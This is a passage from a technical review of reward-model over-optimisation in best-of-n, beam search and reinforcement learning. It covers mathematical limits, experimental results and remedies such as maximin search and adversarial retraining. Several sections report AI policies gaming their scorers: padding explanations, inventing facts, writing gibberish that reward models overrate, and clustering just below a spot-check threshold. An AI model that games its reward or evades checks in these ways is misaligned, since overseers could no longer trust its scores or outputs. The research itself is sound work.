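The search keeps B and returns a wrong solution. If we apply Ng's test to the complete solutions, the search is at fault, because the correct solution scores higher. If we apply it to the first steps, the scorer is at fault, because it rated B above A. In structured prediction, early update treats such a case as the scorer's fault and trains on the partial outputs, which is possible because the annotated data show which partial output is correct. In a reasoning problem, it is less clear what score a partial solution should have.

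### When a perfect guide misleads the search

A process reward model can be trained to predict either the average reward of the base policy's own completions of a partial solution or the reward of the best possible completion. The average is easier to learn because developers can sample completions from the base policy and record their rewards.

Beam search finds the best solution at any width if its guide gives the exact maximum reward reachable from each partial solution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows that a guide giving the exact average reward doesn't guarantee this. In its example, the base policy writes strings of H random bits. A string earns a reward of 1 if it starts with 0 and its second half is all zeros. Every string that starts with 1 earns 2^(1−H/2), and all others earn nothing.

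With H = 20, only one in 1,024 of the strings that start with 0 earns the full reward, so their average reward is 1/1,024. Strings that start with 1 always earn 1/512. For the first ten bits, every partial string that starts with 1 therefore scores higher than every one that starts with 0. By the tenth bit, there are 512 partial strings that start with 1, so a beam of width 512 or less keeps only those, and the search ends with a reward of 1/512 instead of 1. With H = 40, the beam must be wider than 524,288 to avoid this.

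The guide in this example predicts every average correctly and ranks complete strings perfectly, so the whole loss comes from search error. In practice, though, the fix is to change the guide or how the search uses it. If the guide predicted the maximum reward reachable from each partial string instead of the average, a beam of one would solve the problem. Sampling each bit in proportion to the same averages, instead of keeping the highest, would return a string with reward 1 at least a third of the time.

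The average is therefore the right target if the base policy will finish the chosen partial solution in one attempt, but the maximum is a better guide if a thorough search will finish it.

A different search can also make up for some errors in the guide. In another of the paper's examples, the reward is the share of ones in the string, and the guide's scores lag one bit behind. These scores don't help a procedure that commits to one bit at a time, so it averages 0.5. The paper proposes a random walk that sometimes erases its latest token, so that it can act on late information. In this example a beam of two would also work, since it keeps both versions of each new bit until the guide's scores reflect that bit, and so gets every bit right except perhaps the last.

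He et al. prove guarantees for beam search that prunes by the language model's probabilities and uses the reward model only at the end. Let 1/C be the lowest probability the language model gives to any token of the best response. In a hard case they construct, ordinary beam search with C²/16 samples per partial response loses the best response at least half the time, because rare tokens displace it. If the search discards tokens that appear in too few of the samples, it needs only a number of samples per partial response roughly proportional to C and to the square of the response's length, whereas best-of-n can need exponentially many samples.

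Better pruning doesn't remove the reward model's errors. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses, and the base policy writes the best response with probability 1/C̄, the bound on the loss still contains the term

2√C̄ ε,

which neither more samples nor a wider beam reduces. For a response of 20 tokens with probability 0.6 each, C̄ is about 27,000, so an error of 0.001 can cost 0.33 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

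The guarantee also rests on the demanding assumption that, at every length t, the first t tokens of the best response are more probable than any other partial response of that length, by an average of at least κ per token in log-probability. If a rival differs only in its last token, the right token must therefore be at least e^(κt) times as probable as the rival's, so greedy search with exact probabilities would already find the best response. If the right token has probability 0.6 and a rival has 0.4 at the 20th step, κ is at most 0.02. The theorem then requires about 390,000 samples per partial response, many more than best-of-n would typically need to draw the best response once. The constants in such theorems are usually loose, but the advantage over best-of-n clearly depends on κ. He and colleagues also show that, without the assumption, a beam of one can lose the best response at least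 three-quarters of the time, however many samples it uses.

### How wide a beam a noisy scorer can support

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on the width of a beam from the scorer's noise. They again assume independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. One of the n candidates is correct, and its quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. The best of the n − 1 wrong scores exceeds the wrong candidates' quality by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) on average. This luck outweighs the correct candidate's advantage once n is greater than

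n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

If Δ/σ = 1, n̂ is about 2.6, and if Δ/σ = 2.33, it is about 16. In Dalal and colleagues' beam search, each of k partial solutions gets k continuations, so n = k², and these limits correspond to widths of 1 and 4. Because of the exponential, a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. They consider the limit cautious, because a beam of width k loses the correct candidate only when k wrong ones outscore it.

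The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many the search draws. If each draw instead has a fixed chance of being correct, a larger pool usually contains more correct candidates. The table gives the probability that the highest-scoring candidate is correct when Δ = σ.

| Candidates | Exactly one is correct | Each is correct with probability 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 25% |
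| 4 | 55% | 45% |
| 16 | 26% | 64% |

In the last column, accuracy keeps rising far beyond n̂, consistent with the proof that accuracy doesn't decline under equal Gaussian noise. The scores remain useful even with exactly one correct candidate, because a random choice would be right only 25% of the time among 4 candidates and 6% among 16. The formula compares average scores, which doesn't determine whether selection improves accuracy.

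A similar argument covers searches with many steps. Let the quality of a partial solution be the probability that the base policy would finish it correctly. Sampling next steps leaves the average quality unchanged. Keeping the highest-scoring ones can't lower that average, provided that the reward model's errors are independent and identically distributed across candidates and steps. Such noise therefore can't make beam search less accurate, on average, than a single sample.

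Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One was perplexity, which measures how improbable a solution is under the language model that wrote it, so the search favoured more probable solutions. The other was Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on mathematics. The base policies had 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in per cent as the width rose from 1, where the search makes no selection, to 4.

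| Base policy | Perplexity, width 1 → 4 | Change | Process reward model, width 1 → 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 → 71.4 | +0.1 | 71.7 → 75.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 → 54.3 | −5.4 | 59.2 → 65.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 → 38.5 | −3.9 | 42.3 → 51.2 | +8.9 |

Only the scorer differs between the two halves of the table, so the scorer determines whether this search helps. The experiment doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues inferred the limits from the results rather than measuring Δ or σ. They stopped at width 4 because a run on one subject at that width took about a week on one graphics processor. With the process reward model, all three policies did best at the widest setting, so the experiment didn't find a peak.

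The individual figures have standard errors of up to 3.4 points, so chance may account for part of the losses with perplexity. If the losses are real, independent noise can't explain them, so perplexity must systematically favour some wrong steps. In 25 cases where the single sample was right and the search with width 4 was wrong, the wrong solution consistently had the better perplexity. This is weak evidence, because a wider search tends to find better-scoring solutions whether or not they are correct.

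### Dead ends

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, allow for several good candidates at each step. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer, and a dead end otherwise. Suppose a step produces V viable candidates and D dead ends, and that before noise is added, no viable candidate scores more than Γ above any dead end. Each score then gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

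Choose any threshold λ. A dead end is certain to come first if every viable candidate's noise is below λ and at least one dead end's noise is above Γ + λ. The probability that a dead end outranks every viable candidate is therefore at least

Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^D],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

With Γ = σ, one viable candidate and 15 dead ends, the best choice of λ gives a lower bound of 49%. The actual probability is 74% if the viable candidate leads every dead end by exactly σ, as in the table with 16 candidates. With four viable candidates and 12 dead ends, the bound drops to 14%. A weak base policy therefore hurts in two ways, by supplying fewer viable candidates and more dead ends that might score well by chance.

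A beam of width w loses all its viable candidates only if at least w dead ends rank above every one of them. In the example with one viable candidate, a beam of width four lowers the bound from 49% to 22%.

Drawing more candidates at each step has two opposite effects. If each candidate has probability p of being viable, the chance that none of N is viable is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks as N grows. But a larger N also brings in more dead ends that could outscore the viable candidates. Joo and Klabjan show that the first effect is larger when p is constant and the scorer's only error is independent noise. Their model also allows the scorer a bounded systematic bias, which can make the second effect larger.

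Small risks compound over a long search, because the search must keep at least one viable partial solution at every step. If the risk of losing them all is 5% per step, at least one remains after ten steps 60% of the time, but after 30 steps only 21% of the time. This calculation treats every loss as permanent. In practice, a language model can sometimes correct an earlier mistake, so few partial solutions are strictly dead ends.

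The errors of a real scorer are also unlikely to be independent. If it overrates one partial solution, it will probably overrate close variants of it too, and these can fill the beam. Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, selects the set of m partial solutions with the highest value of

(sum of their scores) − B√(sum of K(i, j) over all i and j in the set).

K(i, j) is the similarity between partial solutions i and j, computed from the process reward model's internal representations. It ranges from 0 to 1, and K(i, i) = 1. B bounds the size of the scorer's error. If this error varies smoothly with similarity, the subtracted term is the largest amount by which the scorer could overrate the set as a whole.

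Suppose that two nearly identical partial solutions score 0.90 and 0.88, an unrelated one scores 0.80, and B is 0.3. The two similar solutions total 1.78, and subtracting a penalty of 0.3 × √4 = 0.60 leaves 1.18. The pair scoring 0.90 and 0.80 totals 1.70, and subtracting a penalty of 0.3 × √2 = 0.42 leaves 1.28. Maximin search therefore keeps the unrelated pair, whereas ordinary beam search would keep the two similar solutions.

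Joo and Klabjan compared the methods using two small base policies and a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the MATH-500 mathematics problems.

| Base policy | Budget (solutions) | Best-of-n | Beam search on step scores | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
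| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 combinations of benchmark, policy and budget. Joo and Klabjan report average relative gains of 17 to 35% over beam search. The average absolute gain is about 2 percentage points over beam search and about 1.4 points over best-of-n. The relative figures depend heavily on two competition sets of 30 problems each, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement.

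Maximin search was also less affected by added noise. On 100 problems, noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced the accuracy of beam search by 12.7% of its original value and that of maximin search by 1.4%. The experiment added no noise to the similarities, which may explain part of this advantage. On the same problems, a final round of swaps raised the adjusted score further and increased accuracy from 77% to 79%. The difference is only two problems, but it is consistent with the adjusted score being safer to maximise than the original.

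### Tree search against best-of-n

Step-by-step search needs an advantage over best-of-n to justify its use, because best-of-n is simpler and can also beat a single sample. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the two on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a Qwen base policy and a process reward model, each with 7 billion parameters.

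Their searches included Monte Carlo tree search and best-first search. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly extends a promising branch, uses the base policy to finish the solution and credits the branch with the final score. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution in the tree.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7 | 82 |
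| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4 | 82 |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6 | 56 |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2 | 187 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.8–71.9 | 202–210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0–48.1 | 652–680 |

No tree search had a higher average than best-of-8. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search weren't significantly different from best-of-8 statistically, but beam search used about two and a half times as many tokens and Monte Carlo tree search about 11 times as many. On one problem set, Monte Carlo tree search scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, Monte Carlo tree search would average 73.0% and best-of-8 would average 72.6%. Best-first search did badly partly because it reached a final answer only a little more than half the time.

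At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems. Best-of-8 therefore lost about 7 points by picking a wrong solution when a correct one was available. Best-of-8 scored all eight solutions, so these mistakes came from the scorer.

Choosing the best of 20 candidates at each step instead of 6 didn't help either. It more than tripled the computation and slightly lowered accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues also devised a rule that samples candidates for the next step until the expected rise in score from another sample no longer exceeds a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the rule stops once a step scores at least 0.68. Accuracy with that penalty was 70.5%. More search probably didn't help because scores are less informative further from the end of a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the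 final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, separated the effect of pruning from the effect of choosing the final answer. They counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct, so the scorer could do harm only by pruning. They tested a process reward model and a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. The table shows beam search's lead, in percentage points, over the same number of independent samples on MATH problems.

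| Guide | Difficulty of problems | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Value model | level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Value model | level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | level 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Process reward model | level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Process reward model | level 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 |

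Guidance helped at every difficulty level with one solution. With 32 solutions, independent sampling found a correct one much more often than beam search, even though beam search generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept. The gap widened when the reward model's training had excluded problems at the difficulty level being tested. These figures overstate beam search's disadvantage for a system that must return one answer, because such a system would still have to recognise the correct solution among the 32.

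Yu and colleagues traced each failure of the search guided by the value model to its cause. In 11 to 23% of failures, the base policy at some step wrote no partial solution that could lead to the right answer. In the other 77 to 89%, it wrote one, but the value model pruned it. They counted a partial solution as good if at least one of 4 or 16 completions, depending on the benchmark, reached the correct answer. If a partial solution had a 1% chance of success, all 16 completions would fail 85% of the time, so the true share of pruning failures may be higher.

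They also replaced selecting the eight best of 64 candidates with a weighted random draw. At the most random setting, a candidate scoring 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one scoring 0. The draw still kept a good partial solution more often than the value model's top eight did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on problems from levels excluded from training. One explanation is that the top eight tend to resemble one another and share the same error, the problem that maximin search addresses.

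The type of guide matters as well as its accuracy. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two guides built from the same process reward model. One rated whether each step was correct, and the other estimated the chance that the base policy would go on to reach the right answer. A step that only restates the problem can be correct without bringing the solution any closer. The results below are averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, and the beam searches kept five solutions.

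| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 47.9 | 587 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 46.0 | 19,837 |
| Same, with a majority vote at the end | 57.0 | 19,911 |
| Beam search on chance of success | 58.7 | 12,337 |
| Same, with a majority vote at the end | 60.7 | 12,639 |
| Score-weighted vote over 25 independent solutions | 59.4 | 14,791 |

Changing the guide raised the accuracy of beam search by 12.7 points. With the step-correctness guide, choosing the final answer by majority vote instead of by score gained 11 points, so the search had often kept correct solutions that were then lost when choosing by score. Beam search with the better guide and a vote beat the weighted vote over independent solutions by 1.3 points and used fewer tokens. Step-by-step search can therefore be worth using, but its advantage is small and depends on the guide.

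The step-correctness guide was trained on problems from the MATH training set. On MATH, beam search with this guide reached 77.4%, compared with 70.6% for a single sample. On ScienceQA, which consists of science questions, beam search scored 44.8% and a single sample scored 56.0%. Fadeeva and colleagues then increased both the beam width and the number of candidates per partial solution from 1 to 8, using 100 problems from each of three benchmarks. Accuracy began to fall when these settings reached about 3 on ScienceQA and about 5 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. On MATH, the method remained competitive.

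Gaps in the process reward model's training data could explain this decline. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and solution length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Unfamiliar material also doesn't always cause a decline at these widths. Math-Shepherd was trained only on mathematics, yet it raised average accuracy across Dalal and colleagues' ten subjects.

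## Repairing the reward model or restraining the search

Developers can respond to over-optimisation by retraining the reward model or by making the search less aggressive. Either remedy can also test whether gaps in the training comparisons cause the decline. If they do, adding comparisons that include responses the search selected should help more than adding the same number of ordinary comparisons. The added comparisons should help less against a search that reaches new kinds of response.

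### Adding the search's winners to the training data

Structural support vector machines already learn from what a search finds. The cutting-plane method, which Finley and Joachims studied, trains them by repeatedly searching for the most violated constraint and adding it to a working set until the search finds no more violations. A developer can train a reward model in much the same way by searching for high-scoring responses, asking a judge which ones are bad, adding the resulting comparisons to the training data and retraining.

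The weak point is the stopping rule, because an inexact search may miss the worst violation. The search looks for the output with the highest sum of score and loss. If it always reaches at least a fraction ρ of the maximum, Finley and Joachims show that the worst violation can exceed the one it found by as much as

((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (score + loss of the output found).

If that sum is 10, the hidden excess is at most 1.1 when ρ = 0.9, but it can be as much as 10 when ρ = 0.5. Nobody knows ρ for a search against a neural reward model, so when such a search finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound or the search may have missed the model's errors.

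Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this kind of retraining. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better one. The researchers trained a small reward model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model's weights so that its responses scored higher. The adjusted model wrote the responses for the next round. Reinforcement learning is the search here, but it changes the policy instead of selecting among its samples.

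With the first round's reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive in that range, however the researchers combined the data. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but that dataset was four times as large, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more comparisons help even when they come from the same source.

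The version trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse. This result is more informative because that version had as much data as the first reward model and started from the same network, but was trained on responses written by an optimised policy. It supports the prediction that training on what a stronger search finds removes errors. A mixture of comparisons from every round, with the total held at 1,000, did slightly better, which fits the cutting-plane practice of keeping old requirements when adding new ones.

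Gains flattened after three rounds, and Wolf and colleagues still found some over-optimisation after four in every design they tested. They used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm in every round, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repaired reward model would withstand another kind of search.

Retraining the scorer also did little to improve a policy that had already over-optimised. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting from the original one, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to the loss of variety in the policy's responses, which probably also makes the policy a poor source of new comparisons.

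### Searching for undeserved scores

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for high scores whether or not the responses deserve them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a search for undeserved ones. It trains a language model to write responses with a high value of

s₁ − λs₂,

where s₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, s₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is well above 1. The response must also score higher on the first model than an average ordinary response does. The search therefore favours responses that one reward model likes and the other strongly dislikes.

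The researchers attacked three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the higher-scoring response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the resulting pairs, respectively. When a policy was trained simply to raise the score, the rate was only 18 to 24%. The smallest model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to responses without punctuation. Responses that fooled one model rarely fooled the others.

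To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 of these responses to its training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and retrained the model from scratch. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked. The cutting-plane method uses the same stopping rule and has the same weakness. The researchers acknowledge that an attack based on disagreement can't find a response that both reward models overrate.

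The repair did help against a search with a different goal. Under ordinary reinforcement learning against the repaired reward model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. A rival method, which enlarged the dataset several times with responses taken from other prompts, was less stable. The content of the added responses therefore seems to matter more than their number, which again favours the explanation based on gaps. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, as one would expect if the repaired errors were rare among ordinary responses.

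In the experiments with a gold model, the repair mostly prevented the decline and raised peak quality only a little. It also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Both the attack and the later training used reinforcement learning from the same starting model, so the experiments tested the repair on a new objective but not on a very different search. The token-editing searches that Zhang and colleagues used to find high-scoring gibberish would be a harder test.

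Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial responses made the final policy worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety among the attacks. Mislabelling seems an unlikely cause. No judge had checked the labels that marked ordinary responses as better, but the gold model agreed with nearly all of them in that setting. The researchers didn't vary the number of false labels, so the prediction that mislabelled search failures damage the reward model remains untested.

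### Faults that only another search finds

A repair based on one search method may miss faults that another would exploit. Wang and colleagues used best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward models, starting from the same language models. The formatting accounted for 35% of the overrating in one reinforcement-learning run but none of it in best-of-n. Its share was still −20% at step 100 of that run, so the policy learned the habit during training. Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning can make a rare habit common.

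The policies' habits depended on the reward model. Policies trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details about nonexistent laws, towns and studies when answering 97–100% of test questions, compared with 83–95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama-based model left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10–21% before training.

The reward models were trained on responses from the same starting models that generated the best-of-n candidates. These results therefore fit the prediction that a reward model does worse when the search moves away from the model that produced its training responses. They don't show that this was the cause, because reinforcement learning also optimised the score much harder than best-of-n did.

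Wang and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model's scores during reinforcement learning by checking a random share of responses with the gold models. A checked response received its gold score instead of the reward model's, minus a penalty if the reward model had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of responses gave a win rate about 4 percentage points higher than checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large. Checking 2% barely improved on no checks. Checking 20% also supplies ten times as many gold scores, so the gain may come from better information as well as stronger deterrence.

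Checking only suspicious responses, those that one reward model scored well above another, was no more efficient per check than checking at random. A small excess of responses then appeared just below the threshold for checking, an early sign that the policy was learning to evade the rule.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The second kind of remedy leaves the reward model alone. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a version of best-of-n that penalises responses unlike those the base policy usually writes. The researchers train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The predictor tends to make larger errors on unusual text, so its squared error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system then returns the response with the highest value of

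score − λ × (prediction error).

Strictly speaking, this formula is a new scorer, and the system searches its pool exactly. Relative to the original reward model, though, the method deliberately makes search errors. Unlike retraining, it needs no new judgements of quality.

The researchers tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 responses per question. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best n and then at n = 512.

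| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the fall in accuracy from 7.7 points to 1.5. The exact weight on the penalty mattered little within a range. In a separate run, accuracy at n = 512 was 71.2% with no penalty, 80.2% with a weight of 60%, 81.0% with 80%, and 79.8% with the penalty alone.

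A predictor that reproduced the features more accurately gave slightly worse selections, apparently because it was also accurate on unusual responses and so did not flag them. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network gave at most 74.9% at n = 512.

These results are consistent with the prediction that harder search exposes rare, overrated outputs. In one example, the response the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 had a wrong answer and ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. But the penalty worked almost as well without the reward model on GSM8K, and better without it on the other two benchmarks, perhaps because typical responses are correct more often. The penalty may therefore help by adding a second signal of quality as well as by avoiding overrated responses.

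The method also measures distance from the base policy's outputs rather than from the reward model's training data, so it doesn't directly test whether gaps in that data caused the errors.

### Choosing the top response less often

A simpler way to restrain the search is to pick one of the samples at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be picked. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies soft best-of-n, which returns sample i with probability proportional to exp(λ × scoreᵢ). At λ = 0 every sample is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

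Suppose a pool contains one copy of each of these four responses, the same ones used earlier to show how a lucky search error can help.

| Output | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary best-of-n returns C, which has a true reward of 1. A random choice averages 4.75. Soft best-of-n with λ = 0.2 averages 5.37, because it mostly avoids D but doesn't always pick C. Some search error helps here because the scores are informative over most of their range but misleading at the top.

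The right amount of search error depends on the scorer. If retraining lowered C's score from 9 to 1, λ = 0.2 would average 7.25 and λ = 0.7 would average 8.60, so keeping the old setting of 0.2 would lose much of the improvement.

How far search can go before true reward starts to fall also depends on the base policy. In the earlier example with Gaussian scores and a bad response that appears once in 1,000 samples, true reward peaked near n = 60. If a new base policy wrote that response once in 100 samples, the peak would move to about n = 9 with the same reward model, and best-of-60 would average about −0.5, worse than a single sample. Gui and colleagues likewise found that the risk on real tasks depended on the pairing of policy and reward model.

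*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing the setting. It takes a sample of responses with both reward-model scores and true rewards, converts the scores to percentiles, and finds the n or λ at which a small increase stops helping. For soft best-of-n, this is where

Cov(true reward, score percentile) = 0

among the selected responses. While the covariance is positive, shifting the choice towards higher scores raises average true reward.

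True reward can have more than one turning point as n grows, contrary to the paper's claim that it can have at most one, whatever the true reward is. Suppose that responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of score, and those in the top 0.01%, have a true reward of 1, and all others have 0. Average true reward rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.60 at n = 3, falls to about 0.01 at n = 50, and then climbs towards 1. A procedure that looks for a single point where the slope is zero could select the n at the bottom of that dip. The theorem by Gui and colleagues is safer because it requires average quality to have a single peak along the score percentiles.

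In the experiment with a deliberately faulty scorer, only the top 5% of scores were misleading. Tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward there than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. The researchers also tested trained reward models with 44 million parameters, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning λ kept true reward at its peak, whereas it declined under ordinary best-of-n. When the reward model was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores.

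The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random around a chosen mean. The method comes very close to the highest average score possible for a given KL divergence. True reward still rose and then fell as the mean increased, so maximising the score efficiently does not protect against errors in the reward model.

A limit on n can work as well as a softer choice. In the six code-writing cases where a limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, Gui and colleagues got nearly the same gain from a version of soft best-of-n. These gains don't show why the scorers misranked responses near the top, since less search would help whether the errors came from gaps in training or from noise that was larger for bad responses. They also don't test the predictions about retraining and false labels, because the scorers never changed.

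### Errors upwards and downwards

All these restraints guard against scores that are too high. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares overestimates with underestimates in a setting where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A language model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing features such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. An explanation gets a high true reward if it cites the features that matter and few others.

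The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model against several faulty verifiers. A verifier is the scorer that supplies the training reward. Before this training, the model's average true reward was 0.731. The table gives the results on 96 test cases, with two figures where the researchers did two runs.

| Verifier | Usual direction of error | True reward after training |
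|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | up | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only whether the explanation omits relevant features | up | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | down | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | down | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | down | 0.641 |
| Uses rules with one missing | down | 0.875, 0.840 |

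With the first faulty verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations. In the two runs, the average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The verifier gave the first run's final explanations an average score of 0.940, although their true reward was 0.667.

The model learned no such trick from the noisy verifiers, but they weakened the learning signal. Arunkumar and colleagues call this dilution, which understates the effect. When the verifier misread 15% or 30% of features, the model ended up worse than before training. The verifier with a missing rule gave scores that were much too low but ranked explanations almost correctly, and it did no clear harm.

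Upward errors did more damage for a given amount of misranking. The researchers estimated the ratio at 2.3 in the original experiments and 3.2 in a second implementation, with an uncertainty interval of 1.0 to 10.5 for the second estimate. The direction of the effect replicated more consistently than its size. The verifier that encouraged padding lowered true reward by about 0.22 in the original experiments and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten replications.

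The padding result supports the prediction that stronger optimisation finds overrated outputs and can lower true reward. The other three predictions remain untested, because the researchers built the faults into the verifiers by hand instead of letting them arise from gaps in training data. They also trained a policy and did no search at inference.

In best-of-n, overrating a wrong response should likewise do more harm than underrating a correct one when good responses are plentiful. Suppose 10 of 100 responses are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. If one wrong response is raised to 2, the search returns it, but if one correct response is lowered to −1, the search still returns one of the other nine. If only one response were correct, underrating it would do just as much harm.
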